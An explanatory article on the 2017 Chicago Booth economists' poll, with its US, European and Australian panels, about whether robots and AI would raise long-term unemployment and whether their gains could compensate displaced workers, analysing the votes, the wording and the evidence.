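# The 2017 economists' poll on robots, artificial intelligence and long-term unemployment

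## The panel, the two statements and what was known in 2017

In September 2017 the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), a research center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, asked leading economists in the United States and Europe to vote on two statements about robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The first, Question A, was that rising use of these technologies would probably increase long-term unemployment substantially in advanced countries if labor institutions and job training stayed the same. The second, Question B, was that the gains would probably be large enough to compensate harmed workers for their lost wages. The US economists split on Question A and mostly agreed with Question B.

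The center is now called the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets and runs three panels, according to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*. The Economic Society of Australia (ESA) put the same two statements to its own panel a month after the Chicago polls. ESA's *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017) dates both the US and European votes to September.

### How the panel votes

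The center picked the US panel's members from the senior faculty of the most elite US research universities, deliberately mixing fields, ages and party loyalties, so the panel is not a random sample. The Initiative on Global Markets (2014) defended the panel's size by arguing that about 40 opinions can reflect a larger population if they are representative of it. At best, the panel represents economists at a few top departments. The 2017 poll lists 42 panelists, and labor economics is only one of their fields.

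Members receive each question by email, answer in their own time and may look up anything they like first. They choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The middle answer, "uncertain", is for economists who know the subject and find the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" is for those who feel unqualified to vote. Voters also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a short comment. Faculty at the center settle the final wording, usually after sending the panel a draft and receiving a few suggestions.

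The center tallies the votes in two ways, according to Clark Center Forum's *Methodology*. The unweighted count divides the votes for each answer by the size of the whole panel, so every economist who doesn't answer lowers the share of each answer. The weighted count excludes those economists and weights each vote by its confidence score divided by the sum of all the scores. On Question A, for example, Austan Goolsbee and Katherine Baicker, both at Chicago, voted "disagree" with confidence scores of 9 and 1, so Goolsbee's vote counts nine times as much as Baicker's in the weighted count.

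*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) suggests that panelists' confidence partly tracks their knowledge. It covers answers to 80 questions up to October 2012, when the panel had 41 members spread evenly over seven departments. Specialists in a question's field were about 0.7 points more confident than other members, and confidence was more than a point higher where the academic literature was large. But men were more confident than women, and economists with a Chicago doctorate rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than those with a Berkeley one. The weighted count therefore partly reflects temperament as well as expertise. A later look at about 7,000 votes, pstblog's *explore igmforum* (2016), found less evidence of these personal differences, though its author admits to lacking the statistics to test them. It also found that people who voted "strongly" in either direction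 were more confident, so weighting tends to give strong votes more influence.

Gordon and Dahl's main finding was that the panel largely agreed. Only 6 percent of answers opposed the majority view, and 32 of the 80 questions drew no opposing answers. They looked for liberal and conservative camps and found none, even on questions where a free-market answer competed with one based on fairness or market failure. The economist Justin Wolfers cited the panel as proof of "remarkable agreement among economists on most policy questions", in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*.

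The 6 percent figure somewhat understates disagreement on the panel, because it does not count "uncertain" votes as dissent. On one question about the Federal Reserve's policies in 2011, 41 percent were uncertain and 54 percent disagreed, and Gordon and Dahl treated this as consensus. When they counted "uncertain" as a separate answer, 30 percent of answers differed from the most common one. They also firmly rejected the idea that all members respond alike, finding that some join the majority much more readily than others. Their test for political camps relied on their own judgment of which answer belonged to which outlook. Pairs of members who had worked in Washington for the same party tended to agree, though the statistical evidence for this is borderline. The study was not wholly independent of the panel. Wolfers names Brian Barry and Anil Kashyap as the people who ran the panel, and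 Gordon and Dahl thank Kashyap, who also votes on it, for inspiring the paper.

Their most useful finding for the 2017 poll is that the share of "uncertain" votes was about 25 percentage points lower on questions with a large economics literature than on questions with none, and open dissent was 8 points lower. Both were also lower on questions that follow directly from undergraduate price theory. Question B comes close to that type, while Question A was a forecast about technologies that economists had barely begun to measure.

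### What the words commit a voter to

Question A in the Clark Center Forum's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* begins with the condition "Holding labor market institutions and job training fixed". Labor market institutions include unemployment insurance, minimum wages, union bargaining and rules on hiring and firing. The condition excludes any response by governments or schools, so an economist who expects retraining to get every displaced worker a new job could still agree with the statement. Some panelists disliked the condition. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin, on the Forum's European panel, complained that it "loads the question in direction of unemployment". Richard Thaler of Chicago did not see the sense of it and asked, "We create tools but no one learns how to use them?"

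The forecast in the statement is that robots and AI are "likely to increase substantially" the number of people "unemployed for long periods". "Likely" refers to probability, so a voter who saw a one-in-four chance of a disaster ought to disagree. "Substantially" had no definition in 2017. The center first defined it for its polls in September 2022, as an effect "large enough that it would make a difference that matters" for the behavior in question. It reserved "measurable" for effects whose direction is clear but whose size experts might dispute. The later definition contains no number either, so two economists who both expected long-term unemployment to rise by a tenth could have voted on opposite sides.

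"Long periods" is just as vague. Long-term unemployment usually means at least 12 months without work in international statistics and at least 27 weeks in US statistics, but neither figure appears in the statement. The statement also lacks a time horizon, which is probably its largest gap, since a technology can put people out of work for five years and have no effect on unemployment after thirty. William Nordhaus of Yale supplied his own horizon, strongly disagreeing "for at least the next 20 years" and saying that the period after that would depend on how AI developed.

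### Unemployed, or out of the labor force

Economists count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. Those who give up looking leave the labor force, and the unemployment figures no longer include them. The labor force participation rate is the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one.

Take a town with 1,000 adults of working age, where a factory automates and 20 people lose their jobs for good.

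| | Employed | Looking for work | Not looking | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 30 | 370 | 4.8% | 63% |
| All 20 keep looking | 580 | 50 | 370 | 7.9% | 63% |
| All 20 give up | 580 | 30 | 390 | 4.9% | 61% |

The town loses the same 20 jobs in both cases. If the 20 workers keep looking for a year, they are long-term unemployed and Question A is true of the town. If they give up looking, the number of unemployed does not change, and an economist who foresaw this should disagree with Question A even though the jobs are gone. Robert Shimer of Chicago voted "disagree" on these grounds, reasoning that with institutions fixed, wages and participation would fall for some workers but unemployment would not rise.

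### What "could be used" means

Question B is the statement that the benefits of robots and AI are likely to be "large enough that they could be used to compensate" the workers they hurt badly. This is close to the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, a standard test in welfare economics, versions of which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Kenneth Judd of Stanford and Thaler both began their comments with 'The key word is "could"'. Kevin O'Rourke of Oxford, on the European panel, wrote only "Kaldor-Hicks: seriously?"

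Suppose that automation costs 100 workers $20,000 a year each and brings everyone else a combined gain of $3 million a year. The winners could cover the workers' $2 million in losses and still keep $1 million, so the change passes the compensation test.

In practice a government would have to raise the money through taxes, which discourage some work and investment and take staff to collect. If each dollar that reaches a displaced worker costs the rest of the economy $1.30, full compensation costs $2.6 million and the winners keep $400,000. At $1.60, it costs $3.2 million, which is $200,000 more than the whole gain, so the winners could not fully compensate the workers. The break-even point is $1.50. Panelists had to decide for themselves whether to count these costs. Shimer, who strongly agreed with Question B, said that compensating these workers would reduce their employment further. A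 payment that depends on being out of work gives the recipient a reason to stay out of work, and whatever that person would have produced must be subtracted from the $3 million gain.

In one respect Question B is easier to pass than the textbook test, because it covers only the "lost wages" of workers who are "substantially negatively affected". It leaves out small losses and whatever workers valued in their jobs besides the pay.

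### The evidence before the vote

The center had polled its US panel on automation once before, in February 2014, with two statements about the past. The first was that advancing automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. Of 45 members, 34 agreed or strongly agreed, three were uncertain and one, Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley, disagreed. Nancy Stokey of Chicago argued that if automation had destroyed jobs on balance for two centuries, almost nobody would still be working. The second was that information technology and automation were a central reason median US wages had stagnated over the previous decade. Fifteen members agreed, 13 were uncertain and nine disagreed, one of them strongly. The rest had no opinion or did not answer.

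Three years before the robot poll, these economists were nearly unanimous that machines had not reduced the total number of jobs, but they had no common view on how machines had affected pay. These views did not commit them to an answer on Question A, because a person can believe that employment always recovered in the long run and still expect many workers to be unemployed for years in the meantime.

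By 2017 the best-known figures on the future of work were estimates of how many jobs machines might be able to do. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47 percent of US workers were at risk of automation within two decades. Melanie Arntz and two colleagues, who allowed for the variety of tasks within each occupation, put the figure at about 9 percent of jobs in the rich countries of the OECD. In March of that year, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) objected in *Robots and Jobs* that such figures do not measure the effect on employment, because firms may not find it worthwhile to automate a job that a machine could do, and other industries may hire the people whom machines replace. Daron Acemoglu was a member of the US panel.

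Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effects industrial robots had already had by comparing US commuting zones, areas that approximate local labor markets, between 1990 and 2007. Zones differ in their industries, and industries differ in how many robots they installed. To calculate each zone's exposure to robots, they multiplied each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots that industry had added per thousand workers, then summed the results. For example, an industry with a tenth of a zone's jobs that added 20 robots per thousand workers contributes 2 to the zone's exposure. The two economists then checked whether employment and wages had done worse in zones with higher exposure.

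A US industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe as a proxy for progress in robot technology. They also found that the zones that later got the most robots had not been losing jobs faster than others between 1970 and 1990.

A comparison between zones shows only how much worse one place did than another. Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of trade to get a national figure, because robots in Detroit make cars cheaper everywhere and so support some jobs elsewhere. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the peer-reviewed version, reports a much smaller national effect on employment than their preferred estimate of 2017. All the figures below are for one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the US increase from 1993 to 2007.

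| Estimate | Employed share of population | Wages | Jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, local | −0.37 points | −0.73% | 6.2 |
| 2017, national, preferred | −0.34 points | −0.5% | 5.6 |
| 2017, national, low | −0.18 points | −0.25% | 3 |
| 2020, local | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about 6 |
| 2020, national | −0.2 points | −0.42% | 3.3 |

The local estimates barely changed between the two versions, which suggests that the comparison of zones is more reliable than the extrapolation to the whole country. Mishel and Bivens (2017) criticized that extrapolation within two months in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-of-center think tank in Washington. They called the national estimate unconvincing because its assumptions were unrealistic, and said the effect of robots was small in any case. They have a point about size, since the US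 added about 120,000 robots over the period, and at 3.3 jobs lost per robot that is some 400,000 jobs in 14 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves estimated that the local effect of Chinese imports was nearly three times that of robots.

Some other problem in car-making towns could also be mistaken for an effect of robots, because the car industry's share of local jobs explains 67 percent of the differences in exposure to robots between zones. However, when Acemoglu and Restrepo separated robots in the car industry from all others, the two groups had similar effects on employment.

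The 2020 version also contains the figure most relevant to Question A. About three-quarters of the additional people without work in the exposed zones had left the labor force, and the rest were unemployed. In the town of 1,000 adults, 15 of the 20 would stop looking for work and five would keep looking. The unemployment rate would rise from 4.8 to 5.7 percent, rather than to the 7.9 percent it would reach if all 20 kept looking. When the economists voted in 2017, the paper was still a working paper, with larger estimates of national losses. It covered machines that weld, paint and pack, in a period that ended in 2007, and gave no estimate for AI.

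## How the US economists voted and the reasons they gave

Of the 42 US panelists, 16 agreed with Question A, 9 disagreed and 12 were uncertain. On Question B, 33 agreed and nobody disagreed. The Clark Center publishes each vote with the economist's name.

| Vote | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 1 | 11 |
| Agree | 15 | 22 |
| Uncertain | 12 | 4 |
| Disagree | 8 | 0 |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 0 |
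| No opinion | 1 | 1 |
| Did not answer | 4 | 4 |

The same four people skipped both questions: Alberto Alesina and Raj Chetty of Harvard, Judith Chevalier of Yale and Aaron Edlin of Berkeley. David Autor of MIT misread Question B and meant to strongly agree, according to a note in his comment. The correction changes the totals by one vote at most.

More economists agreed with Question A than disagreed, but those who agreed were not a majority, even among the 37 who chose an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Nine of the 37, or 24 percent, opposed the more common view, which is a large share for this panel. Gordon and Dahl had found an average of 6 percent across 80 earlier questions.

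### What the weighting changes

Agreement with Question A was 38 percent unweighted and 43 percent weighted by confidence. The unweighted figure is lower mainly because it includes the five panelists who had no opinion or did not answer. Without them, it rises to 43 percent, so the confidence scores explain almost none of the gap.

| Question A | Votes | Share of all 42 | Share of the 37 | Sum of confidence scores | Average confidence | Weighted share |
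|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 16 | 38% | 43% | 85 | 5.3 | 43% |
| Uncertain | 12 | 29% | 32% | 61 | 5.1 | 31% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 9 | 21% | 24% | 50 | 5.6 | 26% |
| Total | 37 | 88% | 100% | 196 | 5.3 | 100% |

A group's weighted share is its share of the 37 votes times its average confidence, divided by the average confidence of all voters. For the opponents of Question A, that is 24.3 percent × 5.56 / 5.30, or 25.5 percent. Weighting matters only if one side is much surer than the other, and here the three groups' averages are within half a point of each other.

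With so few voters, though, one vote can change the result more than the weighting does. Austan Goolsbee's "disagree" vote, with a confidence of 9, makes up almost a fifth of the opponents' weighted total. Without his vote, their weighted share would fall from 26 to 22 percent.

Jeff Borland of the University of Melbourne, summarizing the US results for ESA, put agreement at 38 percent on Question A and 88 percent on Question B. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes panelists who did not vote and the second leaves them out. With non-voters included, agreement with Question B was 79 percent.

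The panelists were surer of their answers on Question B, where their confidence averaged 6.6. The Clark Center's *Robert Shimer*, which records one panelist's votes alongside the panel's medians, lists the median answers as "uncertain" with a confidence of 5 on Question A and "agree" with a confidence of 7 on Question B. For comparison, the median confidence a few polls earlier was 8 on the textbook proposition that rising productivity in manufacturing makes labor-intensive services such as education more expensive.

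The four economists who voted "uncertain" on Question B had an average confidence of 7, slightly higher than the economists who agreed. A confident "uncertain" vote can mean that the economist is quite sure the evidence is ambiguous.

### Pessimists about jobs, optimists about the gains

One might expect the economists who feared long-term unemployment to be more doubtful about the gains. They were not.

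| | Agreed with B | Uncertain or no opinion on B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with A | 14 | 2 |
| All others who answered | 19 | 3 |

Of the economists who agreed with Question A, 88 percent also agreed with Question B, compared with 86 percent of the rest. The two views are compatible, but compensation costs more when more people lose wages, so the 14 economists who agreed with both statements must have expected the technology to produce gains large enough to compensate a substantial number of people.

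Views of history did not separate the two sides on Question A either. Of the 16 panelists who later supported Question A, 12 had agreed in the Clark Center's 2014 poll, *Robots*, that automation had not historically reduced US employment. Eight of the nine later opponents had also agreed, and the ninth, Katherine Baicker, had given no opinion. Several panelists had distinguished short-term disruption from long-run effects in 2014. Autor wrote that automation reduced employment temporarily but not over the long run, and Larry Samuelson of Yale wrote that it could cause "significant displacement" and "costly adjustments" without reducing long-run employment. An economist with that view could vote either way on Question A, depending on how long they expected the adjustment to take.

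### Disagreements about the facts

Fifteen panelists explained their votes on Question A, usually in a sentence or two, so most voters' reasons are unknown. Some disagreed about whether earlier machines are a guide to robots and AI. Autor did not rule out a large rise in long-term unemployment but had so far seen no evidence that "this time is different". Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley expected plenty of jobs to remain that need "compassion, communication and intuition". On the other side, Daron Acemoglu pointed to recent research, presumably his own with Restrepo, which found that industrial robots had reduced employment, but he added that AI and more mature robots could have different effects. Robert Hall of Stanford thought the effects had been small so far but could become much larger.

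This disagreement is about the world, so rewording the statement would not have removed it. In 2017 there was also little evidence to settle it. Autor's side could point to two centuries in which employment had recovered, but that record doesn't show what happens in the years before a recovery. Acemoglu had careful estimates, but they were for a different and narrower technology.

Other panelists thought the answer depended on how fast new jobs would replace old ones. Anil Kashyap of Chicago expected robots and AI to both destroy and create many jobs, and found it hard to know whether the net long-term effect would be substantial. Jonathan Levin of Stanford gave nearly the same reason but answered "Yes, with significant uncertainty".

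Michael Greenstone of Chicago came closest to identifying what the forecast depends on when he wrote that the "key is the length of adjustment". If automation displaced 100,000 workers a year for ten years and each found a new job after exactly nine months, up to 75,000 would be out of work at once, but none for as long as a year, so long-term unemployment would not rise. If each search took 18 months instead, the same number of workers would lose their jobs and all would still find new ones, but up to 150,000 would be out of work at once, 50,000 of them for more than a year.

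Greenstone thought that recent research, including Acemoglu and Restrepo's, pointed to adjustment over "meaningful periods of time". Their robot study supports this only in part, because it compared places and did not follow individual workers. The missing jobs could reflect a few people who stayed out of work for years, which would clearly raise long-term unemployment, or a succession of people who were each out of work for a shorter time, which might not.

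William Nordhaus, the one panelist who strongly disagreed, limited his forecast to about 20 years. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he had tested whether progress in computing and AI was about to make economic growth accelerate sharply, and concluded that it was not. The answer depended on how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs to production, which would also determine how far AI replaces workers. His conclusion probably explains some of his confidence about the next two decades. But the paper gives limited support for his vote on Question A, because a technology can be much too weak to transform economic growth and still put many drivers or clerks out of work for years.

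### Disagreements about the wording

Some of the remaining disagreement would have persisted even if the economists had known the future, because they understood the statement in different ways. Jason Potts of RMIT University, commenting for ESA, called the poll "somewhat of a Rorschach test about political economy priors". That description fits much of what the panelists wrote about policy, time and the meaning of unemployment, but it is too harsh on their dispute over whether AI resembles earlier machines.

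The center asked the economists to assume that institutions and job training would stay fixed. Angus Deaton of Princeton expected long-term unemployment to rise, "Not because it must", but because governments would not adopt the policies that could prevent it. He was predicting what governments would do, so he would presumably have given the same answer without the condition. Samuelson also expected a rise but thought that suitable institutions and retraining could do a lot to reduce it, so he might have answered differently without the condition. The votes alone do not show whether an economist was forecasting what will happen or what would happen without new policies.

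Kenneth Judd of Stanford thought existing institutions were part of the cause, because workers facing fewer openings would use unemployment insurance to search for longer. The strength of this effect depends on how long a country pays benefits. Regular benefits in most US states last at most 26 weeks, just short of the 27-week US threshold for long-term unemployment. Many European countries pay for longer, and the statement covered all advanced countries.

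Thaler's complaint about tools that no one learns to use makes clear that he took the condition to mean workers would not acquire new skills. The condition can also mean that existing courses and programs continue unchanged, so a laid-off machinist could still retrain as a nurse if the course had a place. Oliver Hart of Harvard seems to have had something like this in mind. He expected new jobs in health and care and wrote that workers would need training for them, which they would never get on Thaler's reading.

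The missing time horizon caused a similar problem. José Scheinkman of Columbia thought history pointed to a "relatively short-run" increase, and Hart wrote that unemployment might rise at first "but maybe not long-term". Either remark could mean that each worker will be out of a job only briefly, or that the total will be high for some years and then fall back. These two readings lead to opposite votes. If searches take nine months, Question A is false throughout the ten years of automation. If they take 18 months, long-term unemployment is higher for most of the decade and then returns to where it started. An economic historian would call that increase "short-run", but it is enough to make Question A true.

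Shimer's objection about wages and participation is partly about fact and partly about wording. Hall agreed with him on the facts, describing the damage as a shrinking labor force rather than a rise in unemployment, and had already seen "some bad signs" of it. Later research on robots supports their view. Lerch's *Robots and Nonparticipation in the US* compared local labor markets and found that each additional robot drove two workers out of the labor force on average. Lerch and Giuseppe Di Giacomo published the work in a journal in 2026 as *Robots and Non-Participation in the United States*. The estimate of two workers is less than half the 4.5 that Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimates imply (three-quarters of about six lost jobs), so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Both studies find that robots push people out of the labor force, and Erik Hurst of Chicago described the same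 historical pattern in a 2026 Clark Center Forum poll.

Whether Shimer's forecast counts for or against Question A depends only on how unemployment is defined. An economist who shared his forecast but counted anyone without a job as unemployed would have agreed with the statement. The two would have voted the same way if the center had asked about the share of adults in work. The nine economists who disagreed therefore can't all be counted as optimists about jobs.

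### Compensation that could happen but probably won't

Sixteen panelists commented on Question B. Eleven doubted that the losers would get the money or wrote that politics would decide whether they did, and nobody predicted that governments would pay. Deaton added "Not that they will" to his vote. Richard Schmalensee of MIT thought payment was unlikely, and Christopher Udry of Northwestern thought it was very unlikely for most people who lose their jobs. Autor was almost equally sure that the technologies would raise GDP and that the losers would go uncompensated. Acemoglu called politics "the real constraint on redistribution".

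Kashyap doubted that the United States would do much for workers who lose their jobs to machines. He cited the precedent of trade adjustment assistance, a US program that offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. The comparison is apt because free trade is the standard example of a policy whose winners could compensate its losers. Greenstone was blunter about the question itself. He considered it a favorite of academics and of "unclear real world relevance", since the gains from big dislocations do not usually reach the people who lose from them.

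A headline saying that nearly 90 percent of the economists who voted on Question B think the gains from AI could compensate workers would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that workers will be fine. Sapienza and Zingales studied this kind of gap in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013) by putting 19 of the panel's earlier questions to samples of about 1,000 US households. More than 90 percent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, compared with 23 percent of the public. The interviewers then asked people who preferred the rules whether they would switch if the government promised to cut their other taxes in return. Only 17 percent said yes, and about half of those who refused said they did not trust the government to give the money back.

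Sapienza and Zingales hypothesized that economists answer such questions literally, a bit like exam questions, while the public responds to what it thinks will happen. Zingales had an inside view as a director of the center and a member of the panel. The comments on Question B fit their account of economists well. The panelists voted on the literal statement, but they sounded much like the public in doubting that displaced workers would receive the money.

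Nordhaus called Question B "slightly weird" and had trouble seeing where gross job losses fit into the total. The question is confusing because "benefits" can mean either the winners' gains or the net gain to everyone. In the earlier example of the 100 workers, the winners' $3 million covers the $2 million in lost wages, but the net gain of $1 million does not. Anyone who took "benefits" to mean the net gain would have counted the losses twice, first by subtracting them and then by asking whether the remainder could cover them. The large majority for Question B suggests that few panelists read it that way.

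Shimer's warning that compensation would further reduce these workers' employment connects the two questions. Judd had made almost the same argument about unemployment insurance in answering Question A. If governments pay only people who are looking for work, more of the displaced will count as unemployed, perhaps for a long time, whereas paying people whether or not they search will lead more of them to leave the labor force. Topping up the wages of people who take worse-paid jobs would avoid much of the problem Shimer describes, but it wouldn't help those who cannot find a job.

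Three panelists doubted that money could make up for a lost job. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT wrote that having a job "matters even if it does not change earnings" and wondered what would keep people "engaged and emotionally rewarded". Hart accepted that a bigger economy makes monetary compensation possible but thought people might lose self-esteem without a "good" job. Hall wrote that people outside the labor force were unhappy and prone to using opioids.

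None of this contradicts Question B, which covers only lost wages, but a test that also counted the loss of status, company and purpose could easily give the opposite result. The winners in the example can afford at most $30,000 a year for each of the 100 workers, and lost wages take up $20,000 of that. If each worker would want more than another $10,000 a year to make up for the other losses, the winners could not fully compensate them, even with a tax system that cost nothing to run.

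## The same questions put to European and Australian economists

Like the US panel, the European panel had median answers of "uncertain" on Question A and "agree" on Question B. The Kent Clark Center's page for another panelist, *Kevin O'Rourke*, gives the European panel's median confidence as 6 on both questions, compared with 5 on Question A and 7 on Question B in the United States. The center lists 50 European panelists, 13 of whom answered neither question.

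Chicago Booth's *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?* describes the votes only roughly. The panelists were divided on Question A, with nearly a quarter uncertain, and a majority agreed with Question B. "Nearly a quarter" could mean 12 of all 50 panelists or 9 of the 37 who answered. If it was 12, and nobody chose "no opinion", 25 economists took a side. A median of "uncertain" means that neither side had more than 18 of the 37 votes, so the split could have been anything from 18–7 for the statement to 18–7 against it.

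The few individual votes on record vary widely. On Question A, Jordi Galí of Barcelona agreed, Luigi Guiso of the Einaudi Institute in Rome was uncertain and Christopher Pissarides of the London School of Economics (LSE) strongly disagreed. Ernst Fehr of Zurich was optimistic on both questions. He disagreed with Question A, with a confidence score of 7, and strongly agreed with Question B, with a score of 9, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Ernst Fehr*.

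### Where displaced workers would go

Pissarides, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for work on how workers and jobs find each other, expected technology to destroy jobs in some sectors and create them in others. He wrote that such shifts are "common without large unemployment hikes". LSE's *Creating the jobs vital for EU economic revival* summarizes his research with Rachel Ngai, which found that in growing economies some sectors typically expand fast while others shrink or disappear.

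Suppose 100 people make goods and 100 provide services, and machines double what each goods worker can make. If customers then buy 50 percent more goods, 75 workers can make them all and the other 25 need jobs in services. Pissarides (2018) expected most of the new jobs to come from services, and others from engineering and from new tasks inside large companies. His example of new tasks came from banks, where cash machines replaced cashiers but branches kept as many front-desk staff as before, who now advise customers on financial products.

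Changing jobs is easy at the bank because the new job is with the same employer in the same building, but a welder whose plant closes may have to learn a different trade or move. Speed also matters, because retirements can account for most of the decline if the 25 workers leave goods production over 25 years, but if they leave within two years, many will be looking for work at once. Peter Neary of Oxford expected the technology to spread slowly, especially in service industries, which would make Pissarides's forecast more likely.

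Galí thought Question A "must be true in the short run" unless total spending was growing. If output per worker rises by 3 percent and spending by only 1 percent, firms need about 2 percent fewer workers. Richard Portes of London Business School similarly wrote that unemployment depends on macroeconomic policy. Question A holds labor institutions and training fixed but not interest rates or government budgets, so an economist who took this view had to forecast what central banks would do as well as the effects of robots. Per Krusell of Stockholm also allowed for a short-run rise in unemployment, but he expected employment to adjust to the number of people who want to work.

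Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona agreed with Shimer that the damage would appear in wages and participation, and added that the remaining work might be unsatisfying.

Patrick Honohan complained that the wording loads the question, which is only partly fair because the condition leaves existing policies in place. Jean-Pierre Danthine of the Paris School of Economics pointed out that some advanced countries already had adequate institutions for the transition, and aging populations that would leave them short of workers. Costas Meghir of Yale expected flexible labor markets to adjust faster. The condition therefore biases the answer toward unemployment mainly in countries whose institutions work badly. The center left the condition out of a later European poll on AI and unemployment, whose statements in the Clark Center Forum specify a ten-year horizon instead.

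### Does a profitable robot create enough to compensate workers?

Most supporters of Question B simply asserted that the gains would be large, but Krusell argued that if robots are profitable to use, they are very probably more efficient, so "almost by definition" they raise the efficiency of production. Christian Leuz of Chicago argued similarly that if firms generally invest only when they expect the returns to exceed the costs, the gains should be large enough, though he was not sure that anyone would transfer them to the workers.

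The argument depends on what displaced workers earn afterwards. If a firm replaces a worker who earns $40,000 a year with a robot that does the same work for $30,000, it saves $10,000 a year whatever happens to the worker.

| Worker's new wage | Firm's gain | Worker's lost wages | Left after full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $35,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
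| $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| No job | $10,000 | $40,000 | −$30,000 |

If the old wage is *w*, the robot's cost is *r* and the new wage is *a*, the firm gains *w* − *r* and the worker loses *w* − *a*, so the gain minus the loss is *a* − *r*. The robot is profitable whenever it costs less than the old wage, but the firm's gain exceeds the worker's loss only if the robot also costs less than the new wage.

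In a textbook labor market without unemployment, workers earn about what they could earn elsewhere, so every profitable robot passes the test. Krusell's answer to Question B was consistent with his expectation that "there will be jobs". An economist who expected many workers to be unemployed for years could not rely on profitability alone to judge whether a robot passes.

The price of the robot also matters. Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018), who study robots in six EU countries, distinguish a displacement effect, in which robots take over workers' tasks, from a productivity effect, in which cheaper production raises the demand for labor. A $39,000 robot and a $5,000 robot can both displace a worker who costs $40,000, but the first saves only $1,000 while the second saves $35,000. The larger saving is enough to compensate anyone who finds a new job paying at least $5,000. Krusell's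 argument is therefore much stronger for technology that is far cheaper than the workers it replaces than for technology that is only slightly cheaper.

Subsidies can make a wasteful robot profitable. If a robot costs $45,000 a year and tax breaks cover $7,000 of that, the firm pays $38,000 and saves $2,000 by replacing a worker who costs $40,000. Taxpayers lose $7,000, so the country is $5,000 worse off even if the worker immediately finds an equally good job. Profit can also come at the expense of rivals. If pricing software earns a shop an extra $1 million, but $900,000 of that would have gone to its competitors, the shops together gain only $100,000.

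In other cases profit understates the gain. Jason Potts, in his overview for ESA, used the example of self-driving cars, which hurt taxi and truck drivers but give customers lower prices or better service. If all taxi companies adopt the cars and compete on fares, their profits may be no higher than before, while passengers keep the savings. Potts thought consumers benefited most from new technology.

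Eeckhout said that the answer to Question B depended on who owns AI, and that AI might concentrate ownership. As the question is worded, concentration alone doesn't change the answer. In the earlier example of the 100 workers, a single owner who received the whole $3 million could pay the $2 million in lost wages as easily as a thousand owners could. But ownership matters if a dominant owner charges monopoly prices, which reduces the total gain, or keeps the profits where the workers' government cannot tax them.

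Half of the 18 Europeans who commented on Question B either wrote that compensation would depend on government action or doubted that workers would be compensated, much as the Americans had. Neary said that compensation would require "Nordic levels of income support and retraining". Agnès Bénassy-Quéré of the Paris School of Economics agreed with the statement in theory but added that workers "want jobs, not transfers".

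Kevin O'Rourke, the economic historian who dismissed the Kaldor–Hicks test in his comment, voted "no opinion". He had voted the same way in an earlier poll on trade within Europe, when asked whether the average citizen was better off. He said then that he would have chosen "meaningless" if he could, because the average citizen was "a dangerous fiction". He seems to have had the same objection to Question B, which also involves adding up gains and losses that fall on different people.

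### The Australian vote

When ESA put the statements to its panel in October 2017, it replaced "advanced countries" with Australia. All 33 economists who responded voted on Question A, and more than half disagreed with the statement.

| Vote | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0 | 6 |
| Agree | 6 | 18 |
| Uncertain | 8 | 4 |
| Disagree | 16 | 3 |
| Strongly disagree | 3 | 1 |
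| No opinion | 0 | 1 |

Of the 19 who rejected Question A, 14 left comments, and eight appealed to earlier technologies. Bruce Chapman explained that employment had recovered in the past because new machines lower prices and raise incomes, so people spend more and their spending creates different jobs. But several of these economists, like some of the Americans, were describing only the long run. Flavio Menezes saw no reason to expect higher unemployment "in the long run", and Hugh Sibly wrote that new technology does not raise unemployment "after a period of adjustment".

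Others expected the harm to take a different form. Deborah Cobb-Clark thought robots might leave people without work but was less sure that they would cause unemployment. Paul Frijters expected displaced workers to leave the labor force or enter hidden unemployment, but thought there would be relatively few of them. Elizabeth Webster, who was uncertain, thought low-paid jobs with few hours were more likely to increase than unemployment. Rana Roy, also uncertain, argued that low pay can slow automation, and cited a report that crews washing cars by hand were replacing automated car washes in Britain.

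On Question B, Frijters took the word "could" as literally as anyone on the three panels, writing that the benefits could compensate workers or "be used to paint parliament pink". Jeff Borland's overview for ESA described support for the statement as almost unanimous in substance, because most opponents seemed to doubt that compensation would be paid rather than that it was feasible. There is little support for this in the comments, as only two of the four opponents explained themselves. Janine Dixon accepted that the money would be sufficient but worried about welfare dependence, while John Freebairn thought the additional tax revenue would be limited, which is a doubt about feasibility.

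The Australian economists who feared long-term unemployment were also more doubtful about the gains. Only two of the six who agreed with Question A agreed with Question B, compared with 22 of the other 27. The US panel showed no such connection. The Australian pattern may be due to chance, since one group had only six people, but it is what one would expect if the prospects for compensation depend on displaced workers finding other jobs.

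### Why the Australians were more optimistic

The US and Australian percentages below leave out economists who did not answer or had no opinion. For Europe, the table gives only what Chicago Booth and the panelists' pages report.

| | US panel | European panel | Australian panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 38 of 42 | 37 of 50 | 33 |
| Place named | Advanced countries | Advanced countries | Australia |
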